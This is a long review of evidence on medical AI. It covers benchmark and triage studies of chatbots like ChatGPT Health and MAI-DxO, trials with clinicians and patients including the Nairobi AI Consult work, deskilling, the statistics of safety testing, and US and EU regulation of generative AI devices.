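Several products for clinicians that search medical sources before answering did better than the leading general models. The differences among the clinical products were not statistically significant. Doximity, which makes one of them, announced that its product had outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Vishwanath and colleagues had found that general models did better than clinical products on MedQA and HealthBench, so the ranking depends on the test.

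Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their grading program was strict. It often counted an action as omitted when the model's answer only implied it, and some models may not have treated follow-up and counselling as part of the question. The severe-error rates therefore describe what could happen if a doctor took the answer as complete advice, not how often patients would be harmed.

Other tests point to lower error rates in newer models. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study of 222 patient questions in which Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Llama 3 gave unsafe answers 5 to 13% of the time. On the safety scale of Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx v0.3*, which includes models from late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73.5, GPT-6 Astra 68.8 and the older GPT-5.2 60.9. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored −116.6, lower than the score for sending every patient for urgent care.

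An AI wrote the reference answers for this test, partly using models that appear in the ranking. Cortico also set aside some cases, which turned out to be harder. In an audit, 27.0% of answers to those cases were unsafe when measured against the reference answers, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept. The scores therefore probably make the models look safer than they would be with complex patients.

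Omissions also matter in clinical summaries. A doctor can question an invented allergy but may not be able to tell from the text that a real one is missing. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, propose classifying the errors in a summary and then assessing the harm each could cause. A simple count of errors would give a missing allergy the same weight as a missing remark about the weather. The team works mainly at Tortus AI, which develops software that writes such summaries.

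### Changing the question but not the medicine

A model may also do well on familiar questions but fail when their form changes. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct in 68 of 100 questions.

All six models did worse on the altered questions. These are the results for three of them:

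| Model | Original questions (%) | Altered questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6 | 83.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6 | 79.4 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | 80.9 | 42.6 |

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a problem should do equally well on both versions, so the drop suggests that the models rely on familiar patterns. This is plausible, but the altered questions are also harder, because a model has to rule out every remaining option instead of just finding the best one. Without results from doctors on the same questions, it is unclear how much of the drop reflects a weakness specific to the models.

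The two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, lost the least accuracy, which suggests that later training helped. The experiment dates from spring 2025 and provides little evidence about the models of late 2026. It also measured accuracy rather than harm.

NOHARM tested gentler changes. For each case, specialists chose ten alterations that should not affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history. The worst score among the versions of a case fell as more versions were included, but some fall is inevitable because adding scores can never raise the minimum. The comparison between systems is more informative, and the worst scores fell less for the clinical products than for the general models.

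A misleading detail can make dangerous errors more common even when it barely lowers accuracy. In the radiology study, the distracting sentence lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points but raised high-risk errors by about a third, from 2.6% to 3.5%. That sentence was deliberately mild. *No-Harm-Jury* cites much harsher robustness tests in which 94% of previously correct answers failed.

### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

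OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested how urgently the chatbot told people to seek care. They wrote 60 case descriptions and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department immediately.

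The chatbot chose a less urgent level than the physicians had in 52% of responses to emergencies. News reports repeated this figure widely, but it comes from 33 of 64 responses to just four case descriptions, two of an asthma attack and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, the chatbot made no such errors in 128 responses.

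The asthma answers show that a model can identify a danger and still give the wrong advice. ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign that the patient was not breathing well enough, but then downplayed it, partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

In cases where two adjacent levels were reasonable, reassurance from friends or relatives raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%. Only about half of all the changes were towards less urgent care, and most stayed within the range the physicians accepted.

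A more worrying result involved a description of a patient with suicidal thoughts and a specific method in mind. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses when the description contained only symptoms. The banner never appeared when the researchers added normal laboratory results, which do not make such a patient safer.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the study did not represent how people actually use ChatGPT, according to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026). OpenAI had said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). This disclaimer is a weak defence because OpenAI also presented the tool as a way to judge how urgently to see a clinician. The objection about realistic use is stronger, and another research group tested part of it.

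### How the form of the answer changes the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used the original wording and a version written as a patient might put it, and asked for either a single triage level or a free-text answer.

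| Wording and answer | Accuracy, all cases (%) | Emergencies rated too low (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, fixed levels | 81.8 | 17 |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6 | 35 |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7 | 50 |
| Patient's wording, fixed levels | 84.4 | 21 |

Patient-style wording did not lower accuracy when the models had to choose a level. Most of the difference on emergencies came from free-text answers. For a patient with possible ketoacidosis, the models typically advised checking glucose and ketones at once, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check. The graders scored this as care within 24 to 48 hours, which counted as an error. A physician who reviewed two such answers considered both safe.

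Format can also have the opposite effect. In an earlier experiment by the same group, Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency level for a patient with asthma when it had to pick from the list, but recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers.

These results make the 52% figure a poor estimate of how often chatbots in general miss emergencies. They do not show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test it in their region, and its errors still count even if other models have a lower error rate. The researchers also question whether the asthma case was a clear emergency, since their reviewing physician did not think so. The firmest evidence of dangerous advice is therefore the five ketoacidosis errors, out of 32 responses.

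Neither study let the models ask a question and use the answer, although over a third of the free-text replies included a question for the patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted patient replies. The product has also changed. Later in 2026, OpenAI announced Health in ChatGPT, a space where users can share medical records (CBS News, *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?*, 2026).

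Newer general models still underestimate some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 8% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. The more accurate a model was at triage overall, the less often it made this error, though each figure is based on only 50 responses.

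In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify such errors. They rated 23 psychiatric emergencies as less urgent than they were and reported high confidence every time, so a clinician who reviewed only answers with lower stated confidence would have missed all 23. The chatbots reported high confidence in 96% of all their answers.

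## Trials with clinicians and patients

Tests of a model on its own leave out the people who use its advice. A doctor may disregard a correct diagnosis or accept a wrong one, and a patient may not mention the symptom that matters. Researchers have tried to measure these effects in increasingly realistic settings, from simulated patients to working clinics.

### A diagnosis reached step by step

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft (2025), introduced SDBench, a test in which the diagnostician has to ask for the relevant facts. An examination question supplies them all at once. The test uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. *Science* published a revised version of the paper on 22 October 2026.

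Each case starts with two or three sentences. One describes a 52-year-old man in a hospital in Argentina with a fever, failing lungs and an unusually high proportion of red cells in his blood. The case then unfolds as follows:

1. The diagnostician asks about the patient's history or examination, or orders specific tests.
2. A language model called the gatekeeper, which has the full case file, returns only the findings requested. It refuses vague orders such as "blood work" and does not interpret results.
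3. The diagnostician asks for more, as many times as necessary, and then commits to one diagnosis.
4. Another model, the judge, compares this with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.
5. A program estimates the cost of the tests and adds $300 for each visit.

If the file does not contain a result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. An early version replied "Not Available" instead, which revealed to the diagnostician that the doctors in the published case had not ordered that test. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found eight potentially problematic, but none that gave away the diagnosis.

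Microsoft's own entry, MAI-DxO, has a single language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, one chooses tests, and one argues against the leading diagnosis. The fourth looks for cheaper alternatives, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. The team relied on prompts and did not change the model's parameters. MAI-DxO is therefore a good example of a general model that takes on a complicated medical job from a description, as Moor and colleagues had predicted.

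In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model on its own proposed a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO, using the same model, identified toxic exposure in the hospital as a possibility early on. Its questions included one about hand sanitiser, a blood test confirmed the answer, and the total cost was $795.

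### How the doctors were handicapped

Microsoft's 2025 paper reported that about 80% of MAI-DxO's diagnoses were correct, compared with 20% of doctors' diagnoses. The 21 doctors were from the US and UK and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. The doctors worked alone on the 56 most recent cases and spent about 12 minutes on each.

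Nori and colleagues told the doctors not to use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information, because a search could have turned up the published case with its answer. But doctors diagnosing a rare disease would normally look things up, consult a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist.

For the *Science* version, the researchers also tested doctors who could use textbooks and the internet. These doctors got 36% of the hard cases right, compared with 22% for those without references, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). MAI-DxO's advantage over them was therefore a little more than twofold. A Chinese account, DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), also gives the estimated costs:

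| Hard cases | Correct diagnoses (%) | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors with references | 36 | $4,725 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9 | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2 | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a spending limit | 80.9 | $2,241 |

Most of the accuracy came from the underlying model. The five roles added only 4.3 points to GPT-5's score and mainly made the investigation cheaper. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that diagnosis cost less with the AI system than with doctors, but in these figures only the version with a spending limit was cheaper.

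The gap was smaller on more typical patients. *SDBench*, the benchmark's web page by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, describes a second set of cases based on anonymised hospital records. On 325 emergency patients from this set, MAI-DxO was right about 80% of the time and doctors 47%.

This is strong evidence that a general model can investigate a difficult case better than a generalist working alone. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, because MAI-DxO did about as well on the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. But none of the journal's patients was healthy or had a harmless condition, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone who didn't have one. A clinic that sees mostly minor illness would need to know that rate before using the system.

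Studies that followed cases through their stages have also disagreed about how well models perform in the early stages. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another paper in *Science*, in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several kinds of test, including real emergency department cases. The summary suggests that such models may be most useful as a second opinion early on, when information is limited. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, gave 29 standard cases to 21 models in stages. Every model got the final diagnosis right more than 90% of the time, but the models did poorly at listing the possible diagnoses. Doctors use that list to decide which tests to order, so a model that scores well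 on final diagnoses can still have a weakness that matters early in a case. The two studies used different cases and scoring, which may explain much of the disagreement.

### Doctors with a chatbot

In the best-known early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues found almost no improvement among doctors who could use GPT-4, although a doctor should improve with the help of a model if it is better at diagnosis. They gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. A randomly chosen half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

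The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

One explanation is that the doctors did not know how to use the chatbot well. The researchers had given GPT-4 the whole case with a carefully written prompt, while a doctor could ask it a narrow question, as if using a search engine. Another is that doctors who had already formed an opinion gave too little weight to the chatbot's when it differed. The trial could not separate these explanations. Its written cases also suited the model, because somebody had already examined the patient and selected the facts.

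Later trials were more encouraging. The same group tested 92 doctors on decisions about treatment and follow-up, which often have no single right answer. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it and about as high as GPT-4 alone, but they took about two minutes longer per case. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 designed to show doctors where its opinion agreed with theirs and where it differed. Doctors scored 85% if they saw the model's opinion first and 82% if they gave their own first, compared with 75% with ordinary references.

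A 2026 meta-analysis of trials with clinicians found a modest gain from using a language model. This average combines quite different ways of working, so it is a poor guide to how a particular tool will perform. A diagnostic tool can also be useful without improving accuracy. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a clinical trial in which certified AI diagnostic software saved doctors time but did not make their diagnoses more accurate. Such software need not be a language model, but the result shows why speed and accuracy should be measured separately.

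### Following wrong advice

Doctors can also show automation bias, accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it properly, even when other evidence contradicts it. An ordinary trial may not reveal this bias, because the benefit of good advice on most cases can hide the harm from bad advice on a few.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested how mistakes in ChatGPT's advice affect doctors' performance. They gave six written cases with advice from ChatGPT to 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate mistakes in three cases. These doctors scored 73%, while those who received only correct advice scored 85%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

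The course taught the doctors to judge a model's output critically, so training alone was not enough to protect them. The size of the effect depends on the experiment, though. A good model would not be wrong on half of its cases, and doctors who met that many errors in practice might soon stop trusting it. But if errors were rare, doctors would have less reason to stay alert. The trial also compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have with no model.

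A model's confidence may give doctors little warning of its mistakes, as the radiology study by Wind and colleagues showed.

It may help doctors to write down a diagnosis before seeing the model's, because they then have something to compare it with. But in the trial by Everett and colleagues, working in this order did not clearly raise or lower accuracy, and the model's advice contained no planted errors.

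### Members of the public

Patients have less medical knowledge than clinicians to draw on when questioning a chatbot, and they also have to decide what to tell it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 adults in the UK a description of an everyday medical problem, such as a sudden severe headache. They asked what conditions might explain the problem and how urgently the person should seek care. The answers to the second question ranged from looking after oneself at home to calling an ambulance.

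The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine.

Tested alone with the full description, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of doing so were about 1.8 times as high as theirs. The models chose the right level of urgency in 56.3% of cases on average, while the people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group.

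The transcripts show that the exchange failed in two places:

| Stage | Relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full description | 94.9% of cases |
| Model in conversation with a participant | roughly two thirds |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% |

The first loss came largely from what people typed. They often left out details that were in the description, and in 16 of 30 conversations the researchers examined closely, the opening message contained only part of the necessary information. The models could have asked for the rest but often didn't. Small differences in wording also mattered. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

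The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The model typically suggested more than one condition, and some were wrong. People had no good way to choose among them, so their final answers often left out the right one.

The two losses need different remedies. A model could recover much of the missing information by asking better questions. Helping someone choose the right suggestion is harder, because the model has to make clear which possibility matters most and what to do about it. Listing more conditions could make the choice more difficult.

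The results might be better with newer models and real patients. All three models date from 2024, and the participants had no real symptoms, so they could not answer questions that the description did not cover. Someone in pain might also try harder than a paid volunteer. But higher scores on medical questions would not by themselves solve the problem, since these models already recognised nearly all the conditions when they were given the facts.

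Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. The simulated patients did better than real people, and their results poorly predicted how real people would do. This is a reason for caution about SDBench, whose gatekeeper gives accurate answers in clinical language to every well-phrased question. MAI-DxO still has to select the right questions, but without the difficulty of a patient who misunderstands them or forgets an illness.

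### Two studies in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Its clinical officers see patients on their own, much as nurse practitioners do in the US. Each may see five or six patients an hour, with a wide range of conditions. Penda and OpenAI built AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the clinical officers' work.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) explains that the tool runs automatically at important points in the electronic record, such as when a clinician enters a diagnosis or a treatment. A green signal means the tool has found no problem, yellow offers advice on a minor problem, and red warns of a critical one. The clinician decides what to do, and the patient never sees the tool. This design avoids the main difficulty in the study by Bean and colleagues, because a trained person gathers the information and the model receives the whole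 note.

Two separate studies have tested AI Consult, and news reports sometimes confuse them:

| | 2025 study | Trial published in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Quality-improvement study | Randomised trial |
| Clinics | 15 | 16 |
| Size | Nearly 40,000 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Comparison group | Clinicians without the tool | Clinicians without the tool |
| Main outcome | Errors in care, as judged by physicians | Treatment failure within 14 days |
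| Backers | OpenAI and Penda Health | Gates Foundation (funding), PATH (sponsor) |

Devex reports that clinicians with the tool in the 2025 study made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These are relative reductions: for every 100 diagnostic errors without the tool, there were about 84 with it. Penda also coached clinicians and gave them regular feedback to help them use the tool well, so a clinic that only switched on the alerts might see less benefit.

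This study is much better evidence than a score on written cases, because the clinicians were treating real patients under normal pressure. However, OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, and the errors counted were those a physician identified by reading the record of the visit. The study did not establish that patients recovered better.

### Fewer errors and better health

The main outcome of the later trial was patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026) covers patients enrolled between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to use the electronic record with AI Consult and 51 to use it without. Experts then decided whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Failure included death and symptoms that had not gone away.

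Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, according to ReachMD. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease in failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. A statistical adjustment for differences between patients or clinicians may explain the conflict, since it can reverse a small raw difference. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the trial did not show that the tool made patients healthier.

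The trial did find better care recorded in the clinicians' notes. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed the notes without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They judged that the AI group had made better diagnoses and treatment plans, and rated most of the tool's recommendations safe and appropriate. The tool cost about 4 cents per patient.

One possible reason for the contrast is that the trial was too small. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of its authors, told NPR that treatment failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

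A standard calculation gives a similar answer. If treatment fails for 2% of patients without the tool, a trial with 4,850 patients in each group has an 80% chance of detecting a fall to about 1.3%. Detecting a fall to 1.8% would take about 73,000 in each group. In practice, both would take more patients, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results and so provide less information than the same number of unrelated patients. The trial therefore gives little evidence against a small benefit or a small harm.

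The outcome may also have missed some benefits. Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and others have conditions that take much longer than 14 days to cause trouble. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at one of the clinics, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. An alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Finding the defect could make a great difference to the boy's life without changing whether his cold was better in two weeks.

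A less favourable explanation is that the notes improved more than the care. AI Consult reads what the clinician writes and points out gaps. A clinician who has already asked about a cough may respond to an alert by recording the answer, which makes the note look better to a reviewer but changes nothing for the patient. Hiding from reviewers which group wrote the note does not remove this problem. Njeri's example shows that alerts can change what a clinician does, but not how often they do.

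Clinicians in both groups also worked in the same organisation, so those without the tool may have picked up habits from colleagues who had it. That would make the difference between the groups smaller than the tool's true effect.

So far, the Nairobi work supports the claim that the tool reduces errors and improves decisions, but not that it improves patients' health. Better decisions still matter, and clinics routinely adopt checklists and guidelines to achieve them without a separate trial of whether each one reduces deaths. But that reasoning depends on the reviewers' judgments being a good proxy for care, and it is weaker for a tool that could introduce new errors. Nicholas Okumu, a Kenyan surgeon who was not involved in the trial, warned that even an approved AI tool can cause harm and that clinics must keep overseeing it.

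The researchers said that others should test whether the findings hold in richer countries where the standard of care is already high, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. A tool that reminds clinicians of guidelines may help less where they can easily consult a specialist. GPT-4o was also an old model by the time the trial appeared. A newer one might give better advice, but treatment failures would still be rare and hard to study.

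### A conversation before the appointment

Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston tested Google's conversational model, AMIE, with patients in a study that the hospital announced on 9 October 2026. Ninety-eight patients had a text conversation with AMIE at home before their clinic appointment. AMIE asked about their symptoms and history, and the clinician could read the conversation or a summary before the appointment. A physician watched every conversation live and could step in.

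No physician had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. This is encouraging because real patients can be vague or upset in ways that simulated ones are not, but 98 patients are too few to rule out uncommon dangers. The study can show that patients and clinicians were able to use AMIE under close supervision. Because it had no comparison group, it cannot show that appointments went better than they would have with an ordinary questionnaire or no preparation. It also does not show how AMIE would do without a physician watching, which is how a hospital would need to run it to save much time.

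Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. Patients in the emergency department will answer its questions, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. This should show how much accuracy the system loses when it gets its information from patients instead of a gatekeeper. As with SDBench, researchers can measure the accuracy of its judgments before anyone knows whether acting on them improves health.

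### Loss of skill

Clinicians who use a helpful tool could become less able to work without it. The clearest measurements of this risk come from colonoscopy, where AI software marks possible growths on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. This software does one task and is not a language model.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four centres in Poland that had introduced such software. They compared examinations that doctors carried out without it in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to direct their attention.

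The drop is large enough to take seriously, but the study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused it. The centres were doing more colonoscopies by the second period, which could have left doctors more tired or hurried, and the patients they examined without AI may have been different by then. The study also didn't measure how many people went on to develop cancer.

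Njeri told NPR that AI Consult, which uses a language model to check notes, "helps us remember protocols and new guidelines". A clinician who sees the same reminder every week might learn the guideline, or might stop trying to remember it because the alert always comes. Penda could find out which happens by switching off the alerts for some experienced users and comparing their decisions with those they made before they had the tool.

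## Validating and approving a model that has no fixed task

Software that marks growths during a colonoscopy performs one task, so its developer can test it on colonoscopy videos and a regulator can check the results. A general model accepts any task a user can describe, including tasks its developer never tested, as Moor and colleagues warned in 2023. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) now acknowledges the same difficulty, saying that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for its usual testing (quoted in Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*).

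Even on a single task, a test result applies only to the model as the testers set it up. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models appeared to underrate emergencies more or less often depending on whether they chose from a list or answered in free text. A hospital that rewrites a prompt may therefore be using an untested product.

### How many clean cases are enough

Suppose that a model makes harmful errors at a rate *p*, and that testers check *n* independent cases. The chance that they find no harmful errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

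(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−pn). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is about 3/*n*.

In Google's study of AMIE, no physician had to stop any of the 98 conversations for safety reasons. That result is still compatible with a rate of about 3%, or three stopped conversations in every hundred. Much larger tests are necessary to rule out rare errors:

| What the test should rule out | Cases needed, with no harmful errors |
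|---|---|
| A rate above 1 in 100 on one task | 300 |
| A rate above 1 in 1,000 on one task | 3,000 |
| A rate above 1 in 1,000 on each of 50 tasks | 150,000 |
| The same, with 95% confidence in all 50 results together | 345,000 |

The number in the last row is higher because the model takes 50 separate tests and could pass any of them by luck. If its error rate were just above the limit on every task, it would probably still pass two or three. Keeping the chance of even one such pass below 5% takes about 6,900 cases per task.

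A good model can also fail a test that allows no harmful errors. With a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, it would still have about a one in four chance of making at least one harmful error in 3,000 cases. Testers could allow one error, but they would then need about 4,700 cases to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

These figures assume that reviewers notice every harmful error. If they notice only half, the test needs twice as many cases. The cases also have to be independent, so asking a model about the same patient 16 times does not count as testing it on 16 patients.

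### When results can be pooled

Developers would like to combine results from many tasks. If a model handles 60 cases of each of 50 tasks without a harmful error, its 3,000 clean cases put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on its average error rate. But the bound for any one task is 5%. If one task had an error rate of 5% and the other 49 had a rate of zero, the average would still be 1 in 1,000.

Pooling results across tasks is reasonable if a hospital wants to know the total harm and the test contains the same mix of tasks as its daily work. It is also reasonable if the tasks depend on the same skill. A model probably makes similar mistakes when finding a drug dose in a cardiology letter and in a surgical letter, but it may make different ones when reading a scan. Wind and colleagues found that dangerous errors clustered in a few radiology questions, so pooling requires care even within one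 specialty.

Statisticians can also partially pool the data, so that each task's estimated error rate draws on data from the other tasks to the extent that their error rates look alike. This works well when errors are common. When the data contain almost no errors, there is little evidence of whether the tasks are alike, and the estimates depend mostly on the statistician's assumptions.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

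Strictly, a new version of a model starts again with no clean cases, but a developer can run it on the stored cases and compare its answers with the old ones. If 100 of 3,000 answers change in substance, clinicians need to review only those 100. This takes much less work than a new study, but it works only where the inputs were fixed in advance. In a live conversation, a different question from the model would have produced a different reply from the patient, so the old transcript can't show how the new conversation would have gone. Developers who reuse the same cases for every update may also end up tuning the model to them.

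Many medical products run on a model that another company can change, so the company selling the product may not control updates. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes one safeguard that the consultancy proposed to the FDA in 2024, which is to repeat a fixed test every night and look for unexpected changes. A nightly test can detect a large change quickly, but a test of a few hundred cases would usually miss a rise in harmful errors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

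### Where US law draws the line

The FDA regulates medical devices, not AI models as such. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the test, which has four parts:

1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
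3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to one.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

A chatbot that suggests a treatment to a doctor and cites the guideline could pass all four criteria. The same chatbot fails the first if it reads the patient's scan, and the third if it advises the patient directly. One model can therefore be a device in one use and not in another, depending only on the prompt and the product's stated purpose.

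In January, the FDA issued *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) without asking for public comment. The guidance revised the agency's 2022 interpretation, which treated software that gives a single specific recommendation as a device. Under the new policy, summarised in FDA training slides, the agency does not intend to enforce device requirements on some such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate. The commissioner presented the change as a way to promote AI, but the guidance does not specifically mention AI, as Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*.

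The fourth condition, that a doctor be able to check the advice, is the weakest safeguard. Qazi and colleagues found that doctors with 20 hours of AI training still did much worse when ChatGPT's advice contained mistakes. A doctor who is shown a single recommendation also sees no alternatives to prompt a second look.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices in November 2024 and again a year later, focusing on digital mental health devices the second time, MedTech Dive reports. On 18 August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It contains 26 questions and is neither guidance nor policy. More than 500 comments followed, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

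The paper proposes rating each function by how independently it acts and how serious a wrong answer would be. Advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy would rank low, while advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain would rank high, even if the model added "talk to your doctor."

Developers would then test the finished product, with its prompts and safeguards, in two stages. The Innolitics summary details the first stage, a set of benchmarks covering ten areas, including whether the product stays within its intended use, gives the same answer to a reworded question and works equally well for different groups of patients. False confidence and sending everyone to the emergency department would both count as safety failures.

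The second stage, clinical confirmation, could take five forms:

- tests on past patients' data
- "shadow" use, in which the product runs on current patients but clinicians do not see its answers
- conversations with actors trained to play patients
- review of real cases by clinicians
- a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial

This list is sensible, and several of its benchmarks address weaknesses that examination scores hide, but the FDA's discussion paper leaves the hardest decisions open. The FDA asks commenters how large the samples should be. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, objects that the discussion paper does not explain how a developer should define acceptable performance for a product whose outputs vary, a definition needed before any test. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes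 that the paper doesn't say which functions count as devices, and that formal policy could take months or years.

### The European rules

The EU has no equivalent exemption for software that advises professionals. Under its Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its manufacturer intends it to inform diagnosis or treatment, and an independent body usually has to assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a July amendment postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

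The device rules depend on the manufacturer's stated purpose, so they have the same gap as the American ones. A company can sell a general chatbot as a writing and research tool, and doctors can use it for diagnosis anyway.

### Narrow approval and its limits

The simplest solution is to put a general model inside a product with one approved use. The clearest example so far is UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes. According to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* (2026), the FDA cleared UpDoc in December 2025, and its maker announced the decision the following June, calling the app the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models.

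A clinician sets the patient's insulin plan, including the starting dose, the maximum dose and the rule for adjusting it. The patient reports blood sugar readings to an app by voice or text, and the app gives instructions. Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM* explains that the app's language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the dose.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc never mentions a language model, which may be why The Medical Futurist found no authorised device that runs on one when it counted in September 2026. The FDA compared UpDoc with an earlier insulin product, d-Nav, and judged the two substantially equivalent. The summary marks clinical studies as "Not applicable". The company instead submitted software tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

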